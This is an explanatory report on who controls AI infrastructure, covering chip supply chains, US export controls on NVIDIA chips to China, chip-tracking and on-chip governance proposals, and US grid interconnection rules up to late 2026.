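# Who controls AI infrastructure: chips, grid connections, cloud data and model release

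## What a control point is and where AI has them

Building an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model takes specialised computer chips, a data centre to house them and a large supply of electricity. Someone must then decide to release the model before it can be used. Different institutions can withhold each of these. An export authority can block chip exports, and a network company can refuse to connect a data centre to the grid. A cloud provider, which rents out computing power in its data centres, can close a customer's account. A developer can keep a finished model to itself, and in some circumstances a government can order it to.

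A control point is a place in the making or use of AI where one party can allow, refuse, slow or observe what others do. Internet researchers used the same idea earlier. Clark (2012), in *Control point analysis*, asked who can directly control how the internet works, what options those actors have, and how others can influence them. He observed that laws, procurement and research funding shape the internet indirectly, through their effect on actors such as internet service providers. Much of AI works this way too. Private companies own most of the chips, so a government that wants to stop a training run usually has to act on the company whose machines would run it.

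### Authority, ability and knowledge

Control can mean the legal authority to refuse something, the practical ability to stop it, or knowledge of what is going on. Someone who has one of these powers often lacks another, though people often assume they go together.

*Internet Points of Control* (2003), by Jonathan Zittrain, describes a Pennsylvania law that let the state attorney general obtain a court order requiring internet service providers to block residents' access to illegal pornography. The providers did the blocking on their own equipment. The attorney general had legal authority but could not block the sites directly or see who was visiting them.

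Someone can have the practical ability to interrupt a system without any authority to do so. In 2008 a ship's anchor severed two undersea cables near the Egyptian coast, and large parts of the Middle East and South Asia lost their internet connections. The ship's crew had no right to interrupt internet traffic and could not see what was in it. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) uses the incident to show how much traffic depends on a few physical links.

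The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models but has no power to act on what it learns. In May 2026 CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with safeguards reduced or removed. All five major US developers had by then agreed to early testing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, but the agreements were voluntary and CAISI had no permanent legal standing. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to it. Its tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision in June 2026 to block Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

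By November 2026 the office had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), drawing on the same Associated Press report, adds that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Fewer people outside government therefore now learn what its testers find.

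### From chip factory to released model

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) traces the chain from the machines that make chips, using market figures from 2024 or before. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. The designs come from other companies, above all NVIDIA, which had over 90 per cent of the market for designing the graphics processing units (GPUs) that data centres use for AI.

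Finished chips go into servers, which go into data centres. One NVIDIA server with eight H100 chips, a leading model in 2024, draws 10.2 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 such chips therefore needs 2,500 servers and more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. An ordinary commercial supply can't deliver that much, so the operator needs a grid connection, meaning the right and the physical link to draw a stated amount of power from the electricity network.

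Most AI developers rent chips from a cloud provider and use them over a network. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate this market outside China. The provider keeps the machines, so it can record which customer rented which chips and for how long, and it can cut off the customer's access.

The developer trains a model on those chips. The model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts step by step as data passes through. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. Developers then refine the model, for example with human ratings of its answers. This refinement typically takes much less computing than the main run.

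Release means making the model available outside the developer, to chosen partners, to paying users or to everyone. If the developer keeps the weights on machines it controls, it can withdraw the model later. If it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy, and the developer cannot recall it. Running a model also takes computing power. A single answer needs far less than training did, but the total across millions of users is large. Amazon's cloud business has estimated that running models makes up 90 per cent of its machine-learning workload. A cloud provider therefore keeps some control over a widely used model after its release.

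The table sets out who holds each of the four control points on this path.

| Control point | What a holder can refuse | Public holders | Private holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturing equipment, chips, or leave to export them | Export control agencies, such as the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | ASML, TSMC, NVIDIA |
| Electricity and grid connection | A connection, or the amount of power a site may draw | Energy regulators and planning authorities; state-owned network companies in some countries | Electric utilities and private network operators |
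| Cloud computing and usage data | Rented chips, or access to records about customers | Governments that can require customer checks or reports; publicly funded computing centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google and smaller providers |
| Model release | Access to a finished model | In the US, the Commerce Department through export controls; CAISSI can test but cannot refuse | The developer; once weights are public, nobody |

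### Why computing power is the easiest input to govern

Chips are an important control point because the other ingredients of AI are hard to restrict. Sastry and colleagues compare computing power, or compute, with data, algorithms and skilled people. They argue that compute is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected and measured, people can be denied access to it, and so few companies supply it.

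Large AI clusters are detectable because they fill industrial buildings, need planning permits and use as much electricity as tens of thousands of US households. A satellite image may show a data centre, but an outsider needs the operator's records to tell which model is running inside, or whether the machines are doing AI work at all.

Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object that only so many people can use at once. Whoever possesses it can shut out everyone else, if only by unplugging it. Algorithms and datasets are not excludable in this way, because anyone with a published copy can make more. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method.

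Compute, unlike the talent of a research team, can be quantified with a short calculation. The compute in a training run equals the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the running time. Sastry and colleagues use a peak speed of 990 trillion operations a second for an H100 and assume that a run achieves 30 per cent of it. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order (since revoked), would then take about 94 million chip-hours, or some 195 days on 20,000 chips. A regulator who knows the size of a cluster can work out whether it could have carried out such a run in a given period.

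The fourth property, supply chain concentration, means a government has few companies to deal with. Competitors cannot easily replace those companies, because extreme ultraviolet lithography took decades and billions of dollars to develop. In the same comparison, a trained model scores low on detectability and quantifiability, which helps explain why governments found a way to control chip exports well before they had a settled way to control model releases.

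Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. Visibility means finding out who is developing what, for instance by requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs or by keeping an international register of AI chips. Allocation means changing who gets compute. Public programmes in the US, the UK and the EU offer it to academic researchers who could not otherwise afford it, and export controls withhold it from rival states. Enforcement means using compute to make developers comply with rules. A cloud provider could refuse a large job until the customer submits an audit, or a chip could stop working when its digital licence expires. The most speculative proposal would require several parties to approve a risky training run cryptographically before it could start, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one authorised person to unlock them. The co-authors disagree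 about which measures would be desirable, and they warn that the same tools could be used for surveillance or to entrench those already in power.

A common objection to governing AI through chips is that better algorithms are steadily making chips matter less. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls this the most widely discussed structural threat to the approach. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), published estimates of how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 a year. The paper concludes that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations today. After three years at the low rate, it would take about 4 × 10²⁴, which would still occupy 20,000 H100s for about a week. At the high rate,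 it would take less than 5 × 10²⁰, which a single H100 could finish in under three weeks. It would be rash to assume that the highest estimate will hold for three years, but the range is too wide for anyone to say with confidence how long control over chips will last.

The reply from Sastry and colleagues distinguishes a fixed level of capability from the frontier, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the time. A fixed level gets cheaper to reach every year, but the frontier gets more expensive because developers with the most chips also benefit from better algorithms and use them to go further. As long as larger training runs keep producing more capable models, a small number of companies will build the strongest ones, and governments can reach those companies through their chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about splitting a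 training run across many sites. The technique changes where the chips can be but does not reduce how many a developer needs, and the largest cloud companies can adopt it too.

This reply works well for a government that wants to oversee whoever is in the lead. It is much less useful for preventing anyone from gaining a particular capability, such as help with designing a pathogen. Sastry and colleagues more or less concede this. They advise using the powerful, governable compute while it lasts to build defences against what people will later do with compute that can't be governed.

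### Cutting others off and watching them

Concentrated supply chains give power to states as well as to ordinary regulators. Farrell and Newman explain this in terms of networks. Businesses seeking efficiency tend to route their dealings through a few well-connected hubs, which become costly to leave once established. A state with jurisdiction over a hub can then use it against others in two ways. It can limit or penalise their use of the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also collect the information that passes through, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people could observe everyone else.

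Jurisdiction over a hub is not enough to let a state collect information from it or cut other countries off from it. The state also needs laws and agencies that let it give orders to the hub, and it may have them for one purpose but not the other. SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its headquarters are in Belgium, and the United States and its European allies can read its traffic and expel a country's banks from it if they agree to do so. The United States can obtain information from the companies at the centre of the internet without asking any ally, but it has no domestic institutions for demanding that those companies cut another country off.

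The distinction between monitoring users and cutting off their access also applies to AI hardware. A manufacturer usually can't see much of what a buyer does with a chip after the sale, so control over chip sales works mainly as a chokepoint, a way to deny access. A cloud provider keeps the chip, so it can both monitor customers and cut them off. However, once it cuts a customer off, it no longer gets new records of that customer's activity.

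### What it means to own a permission process

A control point with rules about who may proceed has a permission process, the steps by which a party requests approval and gets a decision. The process may be based on a statute or only on habit. Its owner is the body that has the authority to make the final decision, must make it by a known deadline, and is accountable for it.

Each part of this definition guards against a different failure. If the body lacks final authority, an applicant can satisfy it and still face objections from another office. If there is no deadline, the body can refuse by staying silent while the applicant keeps paying for an idle building or an unreleased model. If nobody answers for the decision, a mistaken refusal may stand because courts, legislatures and ministers have no one to question. Sastry and colleagues recommend accountability safeguards for any control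 over compute, including judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports.

An organisation can hold a control point without running a permission process. NVIDIA can turn a customer away, but it generally doesn't have to answer that customer by a set date or explain its decision to the public. Governments can leave the same gaps. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced AI models, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would begin to use it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Developers could not learn from the announcement which office would give them an answer, how long the answer would take, or where to complain about it.

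## Control over the supply of chips

An AI processor needs a fast supply of data, which it gets from high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. If one of them stopped deliveries, finished chips would run short, much as they would if ASML, TSMC or NVIDIA did. The exporting country's government can also forbid a sale, and the importing country's government can refuse to let the chips in.

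NVIDIA's share of over 90 per cent covers only the design of data-centre GPUs. Google designs a different kind of AI chip, the tensor processing unit, and *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts Google's holding at about a quarter of the world's AI computing power. China has also become a separate market, with Huawei as the main domestic supplier. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told investors that the company's share there had fallen from 95 per cent to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

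### Allocating chips and forbidding sales

When chips are scarce, the company that sells them decides who gets them first. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that he had wanted 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and had received 16,000. Huawei could make about 750,000 that year for all its Chinese customers. Tom's Hardware takes these figures from a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed. If they are right, DeepSeek ran short of Huawei chips even though no export ban prevented Huawei from selling to it.

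NVIDIA makes similar choices about what to manufacture. It had largely stopped making its Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, to concentrate on the newer Blackwell generation. *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reported that NVIDIA restarted H200 production for Chinese customers in March 2026. The US government had licensed the sales, but they could not have gone ahead if NVIDIA had kept its factory slots for Blackwell.

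A government can forbid a sale, but it doesn't usually decide who gets the chips instead. In a shortage, the seller may lose very little. After the United States tightened its rules in November 2026, the investment bank Jefferies forecast that NVIDIA could lose between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue the next year. But Colette Kress, then NVIDIA's interim chief executive, expected no effect on total revenue because of the backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, the controls redirect NVIDIA's chips to other buyers without reducing its sales.

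Congress has considered directing chip allocation itself. The Gain AI Act would have given American companies a chance to buy AI chips before they could be sold to China. NVIDIA led lobbying against it with White House support, and Congress dropped it from the annual defence bill in late 2025, as Eastland recounts in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

The US government can forbid sales of chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan because, under the foreign direct product rule, it claims jurisdiction over many foreign products made with American technology, software or equipment. A chip covered by the rule remains covered when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

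BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls, also requires foundries to do some of the checking. In January 2025 it published *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a rule for companies that manufacture and package chips. A foundry must presume that certain advanced processors it makes for a customer are restricted data-centre chips unless it can show otherwise. A November 2026 rule removed two of the ways to do so for designers from China and some other countries.

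ASML also has power because its machines need servicing. The proposed Match Act would require the company to get US permission before servicing restricted machines in China. Eastland notes that an earlier version would have banned the work outright. American officials would have to negotiate with allies before applying the controls abroad. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, so the company and the Dutch government have a lot to lose.

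### What a US export licence covers

BIS keeps a list of controlled items with a technical description of each. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and servers that contain them. A company must apply for a licence before sending a listed item to a controlled destination.

The main technical measure is total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its score is 990 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The rules BIS issued in October 2023 covered any chip scoring 4,800 or more.

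A second measure, performance density, deals with chips designed to stay under the limit. It is the processing score divided by the area of the silicon. The first controls, in October 2022, did not cover chips whose connections to other chips were slow enough, and NVIDIA designed versions for China that met this condition. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted performance density, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains. The new measure covers small chips with a lot of computing power per square millimetre, which a buyer could otherwise combine in large numbers. Exporters must still notify BIS before exporting some chips just below the limits.

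The United States began controlling exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. A country trying to build its own AI chips needs this memory, since a good processor is of limited use without memory to match.

The strictest rules apply to Macau and to 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The 2023 rules extended licence requirements to 43 countries in all, partly to stop goods reaching China through intermediaries. In mid-2026 BIS issued guidance that subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence even outside China. By then some had bought chips through countries such as Malaysia. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* repeats a claim that they had acquired hundreds of thousands,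 though nobody has published a reliable count.

BIS announces in advance how it will treat each kind of export license application. Under a presumption of denial, an applicant should expect to be turned down, while under case-by-case review, BIS and the other reviewing agencies may approve or deny the application. A company planning a production run needs to know which policy applies because it may have to commit money months before it gets an answer.

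### US policy from the diffusion rule to the end of 2026

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced a *Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* of AI technology (2025), known as the diffusion rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies would have faced few limits, while many other countries would have received a fixed allocation of computing power. Data-centre operators could apply for a standing authorisation if they met security conditions. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models.

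Companies did not have to comply with the AI diffusion rule until 15 May 2025. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The older controls on China and the Middle East stayed in place. BIS did not formally rescind the diffusion rule until November 2026, so for eighteen months companies had to plan around a regulation that was still law but that officials had said they would not enforce.

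Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns* reported that by July 2025 the Commerce Department had drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand to stop chips passing through them to China. The government reportedly withdrew another draft rule in 2026. BIS released the replacement rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they send BIS monthly reports of what they shipped and to whom. The rule also restricts renting chips remotely to Chinese companies.

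Some members of Congress want to limit the president's control over chip exports. In December 2025 six senators introduced the SAFE Chips Act, which would have made the government refuse export licences for at least 30 months for any chip more powerful than those already permitted, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). Later that month President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the more powerful H200. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for a bill that would set two performance thresholds, one for requiring a licence and a higher one for banning exports to countries of concern. It would also let Congress block an individual licence by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and agreed with a post complaining that it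 would restrict the president, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act in the annual defence bill. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It was likely to pass, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but as of 4 December neither chamber had voted on the final package.

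### The H20 and the revenue share

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China, with performance low enough to satisfy the 2023 rules. In April 2025 the US government told the company it would need a licence anyway. BIS can impose a licence requirement on one company, without a general rule, by sending it an is-informed letter. NVIDIA disclosed a $5.5 billion charge linked to the new controls, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026).

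The government changed its mind within months, and in August 2025 the White House announced that NVIDIA and its competitor AMD could sell such chips in China if the US government received 15 per cent of the sales (Los Angeles Times, *Why is Nvidia's CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*, 2025). In December AMD's chief executive was still saying that the company was prepared to pay. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the purpose of export control. A payment to the Treasury does not reduce any danger a chip poses to national security, and there is little reason to require a licence for a chip that poses none.

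China's government discouraged its companies from buying NVIDIA's H20 chip. The Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged hidden access points in the chip. State media called the H20 unsafe and outdated, and the authorities barred state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips.

### The H200: two governments, one sale

The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20. After President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, BIS put the policy into law with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. The rule moved exports of certain chips to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.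 The H200 scores about 15,800 and has a bandwidth of 4,800. The rule attaches several conditions:

- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert foundry capacity from making their chips.
- Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test every shipment there before export, though it may test a sample and need not check each chip.
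- The buyer must secure its site and screen the people who will use the chips.

The first condition does some of what the Gain AI Act was meant to do, but only for sales of chips in this class to China. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 licence applications a year.

The US government now collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips enter the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan, though news reports often describe it as a cut of sales. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which helps explain why the chips take this route. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI* adds that Chinese officials worried that someone might tamper with the chips while they were in the United States. US authorities had reportedly hidden trackers in some AI chip shipments to catch smugglers, which gave the officials some grounds for suspicion,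 although hiding a tracker in a shipment is different from introducing a flaw into a processor.

Chinese buyers needed both a US licence and, for each purchase, approval from China's National Development and Reform Commission, the state's main economic planning body. In January Chinese authorities reportedly gave ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy a combined total of more than 400,000 H200s. By May the US Commerce Department had cleared about ten companies, but NVIDIA had delivered nothing to them because the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government. In July a US official still described shipments as minimal.

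The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, together about 5 per cent of the January figure. Most of the chips the companies could buy under their US licences had to stay outside the mainland, largely in Hong Kong. Around 600,000 H200s were waiting there by November because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports, according to Reuters reporting cited in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

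A sale needed approval from both governments, so the number of chips reaching the mainland could not exceed the smaller of the two allowances. ByteDance's American allowance was 75,000 chips according to Engadget and up to 100,000 according to Tom's Hardware. Beijing admitted about 10,000, so a larger American allowance would have made no difference. BIS published its conditions, while the Chinese commission left orders unanswered for about eight months, which had the effect of a refusal.

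The number of chips makes a large difference to how long a developer's training run takes. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100. At 30 per cent of that speed, 10,000 H200s would need about 390 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. The 600,000 in Hong Kong could in theory finish it in under a week, though nobody has linked that many chips for one run.

NVIDIA itself then stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, Kress told investors on 17 November 2026. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. NVIDIA had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) points out that this figure covers all licensed Hopper products, so it can't be used to count H200s. It also can't account for the chips in Hong Kong, because $2.4 billion for 600,000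 of them would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of their price.

Whether the policy worked depends on its purpose. Supporters argued that selling a somewhat older chip would earn money and slow China's efforts to replace NVIDIA. Beijing's restrictions undermined that aim by preserving demand for Huawei's chips. People who feared that the sales would strengthen Chinese AI got much of what they wanted, mostly because of those restrictions.

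### Territory, operator and chip maker

The amount of computing power in a country is a poor guide to how much of it the country controls. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) distinguish between where the computing hardware is located, which company runs it, and who made its chips. A government may be strong on one of these measures and weak on the others. On the first measure, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the United States hosted around 75 per cent of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, against less than 5 per cent for the European Union.

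Malaysia hosts many data centres but designs none of the leading AI chips. Its government can still regulate chips within its territory. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to move advanced American AI chips through the country, according to The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments*. In November 2026 its trade minister said that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

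Foreign companies run some of Malaysia's most important data centres. Oracle, an American company, has invested heavily in data centres there. Megaspeed, based in Singapore, runs others and bought more than $4.8 billion of NVIDIA chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). US officials have been investigating whether some of those chips reached China, which Megaspeed denies. Malaysia can inspect these companies' buildings, but their owners and many of their records are abroad.

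Control over chips gives the United States power over all of these sites. Under the November 2026 rule, Oracle can bring advanced chips into Malaysia without a licence if it meets the reporting terms, while a Malaysian company building an identical data centre there must apply to Washington for one. The three-way distinction explains Malaysia's position well, but it can make the levels seem more independent than they are. In this case, the United States uses its control over chips to favour American operators in Malaysia. "Who made the chips" also covers both NVIDIA, which designs them, and TSMC, which manufactures them, although the two companies answer to different governments.

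### Tracking chips after they leave

An export licence records where a chip is supposed to go, and smugglers exploit the lack of any later check. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had once said there was no evidence that AI chips were being diverted. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed computers with NVIDIA chips were being smuggled into China, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. He maintained that NVIDIA had not knowingly sold restricted chips to a smuggler.

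The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to check whether chips have moved. The options include on-site inspections, statements from the company holding the chips, and location signals from the chips. Inspections need no new technology, but there are many data centres to visit. Statements cost little but depend on the company's honesty.

A location signal can work by timing a chip's replies. A computer at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message was sent, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer. The method can identify the region a chip is in, but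 not the building. It fails if someone extracts the key. A smuggler can also keep the chip offline so that it sends no reply, although the missing reply may prompt an inspection.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether this is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who worked on the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On 30 November NVIDIA announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can report processors'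 locations for US government audits. This is strong evidence that location tracking works with cooperative customers, but much weaker evidence that it works with customers who are trying to cheat.

The Chip Security Act leaves the Commerce Department considerable freedom. Under the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the department has up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. The requirement can include only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, so manufacturers wouldn't have to develop new security hardware by that deadline. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill provides for "periodic" inspections, which would let a smuggler prepare for a visit. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it by inspecting without warning.

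In early December 2026 the Chip Security Act, like the AI Overwatch Act, had been cleared for the defence bill but was not yet law. A separate bill, the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, would pay whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines that their information brings in, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate passed the bill in May 2026, but it still needed a vote in the House at that point.

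More ambitious proposals would put controls inside the chip to measure or limit what it does. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those most useful for an international treaty are the least developed. One of these is on-chip metering, which would count a chip's operations. The H100 already contains counters that could do some of this, but they were designed for finding faults, and an operator can access them through the chip's low-level software. Another design would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each able to halt essential circuits when its licence ran out. They would occupy less than 1 per cent of the chip, but a determined attacker could reach them physically. A third design would place one guard processor in a sealed enclosure between the AI chip and the outside world. This is easier to protect, but nobody has measured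 how much it would slow the chip down.

None of these designs has a working prototype secure enough to enforce a rule. The paper cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the chips are in use. If the leading manufacturers began at the end of 2026, governments could rely on metering some time between 2032 and 2034.

### Time, and chips already sold

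Chip controls restrict new deliveries, so their effect builds up slowly. A developer that loses access to new chips can keep training on the ones it has. When a rule takes a long time to prepare, buyers can stock up or make other arrangements. The rule of November 2026 came sixteen months after reports of the draft for Malaysia and Thailand. Days before it appeared, Reuters reported that Chinese AI companies were trying to lock in capacity at overseas data centres. Shipments already on their way could still go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

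The November rule applies to some chips that have already left the factory. A foreign data centre operator needs a licence from BIS to start using them to supply a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company, even if it bought the chips lawfully years before. Operators that were already providing such a service have 90 days to get a licence. If one ignores the deadline, the US government can cut off its future supply of chips, but the chips it already has will keep running.

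## Control over electricity and grid connection

Chips are little use without a grid connection, and in the United States several bodies share the authority to grant or refuse one. The local utility owns the wires. In much of the country, a regional grid operator runs the high-voltage network and the wholesale market for a group of utilities. A state commission regulates what each utility charges its customers, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates transmission between states. Local officials decide whether a company may build on the site.

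### From request to first power

A developer first asks the utility for a specific number of megawatts at a specific site. If the request is big enough, the site counts as a large load and needs its own study. FERC (2026) suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at a single site, with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts and a connection above 69 kilovolts. The suggestion was part of an order to PJM, the grid operator for all or part of 13 states between the mid-Atlantic coast and Chicago.

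The connection request joins a queue, traditionally in order of arrival. Engineers then simulate the network with the new load, both at the busiest hours and after the failure of a major line or power station, to see whether any equipment would overload. If so, they list the upgrades the network needs, such as a transformer, a substation or a new line.

If a utility spreads the cost of grid upgrades over all its customers, households may end up paying for a line to a data centre that never opens. The Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, has proposed limiting the amount shared across its region to $500,000 per megawatt requested or $25 million, whichever is less, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). A 300-megawatt data centre that needed $100 million of upgrades would have to pay $75 million itself. FERC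 approves transmission charges of this kind, and state commissions decide how utilities pass them on to retail customers.

The developer then signs an agreement that fixes the amount of power, the payments and the operating rules. In November 2026 PJM proposed one such rule, which would require data centres to stay connected through brief disturbances. If many of them switch to backup generators at once, the sudden loss of demand can destabilise the grid. The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026) quotes PJM as wanting to prevent a repeat of an incident on 22 July. Once the upgrades and the agreement are in place, the utility starts supplying power to the site, often in stages.

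Waiting times vary widely by region. Interconnection studies by the grid operator PJM take about two years, according to *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half* (2026) on its news site, PJM Inside Lines. Building the grid upgrades can take longer. Dominion Energy, the main utility in northern Virginia, said in 2024 that the largest new data centres there might wait up to seven years for power.

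The developer also needs local permission, which it usually seeks at the same time. In March 2025 Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, ended a rule that had let companies build them in some areas without a vote of the county board. A state or local air-quality agency must also approve the emergency diesel generators that most sites keep. The local government or the air-quality agency can stop a project even if the developer has secured enough power.

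### Texas: a law, a queue and a pause

Texas can act more directly than most states. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs a grid that covers most of the state and has few links to neighbouring grids, so it is largely outside FERC's jurisdiction. The Public Utility Commission of Texas, whose members the governor appoints, oversees ERCOT.

In June 2025 Texas enacted Senate Bill 6, a law on customers that want 75 megawatts or more. POWER Magazine's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026) sets out its terms. An applicant must show that it controls its site and must commit money before ERCOT will study the project. It must also disclose any substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas, and any backup generation that could cover at least half its demand. In an emergency, ERCOT may tell sites with such generation to use it and draw less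 from the grid. If a power shortage forces utilities to cut customers off, they must include large loads connected after 2025, unless those loads are critical. The commission has until 31 December 2026 to put the law into effect.

By late July 2026, companies had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 474 gigawatts. The highest demand the grid had ever met was 91 gigawatts, on 22 July. Casper (2026) reported in *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* that more than 1,800 projects were waiting, and data centres accounted for about 90 per cent of the power requested.

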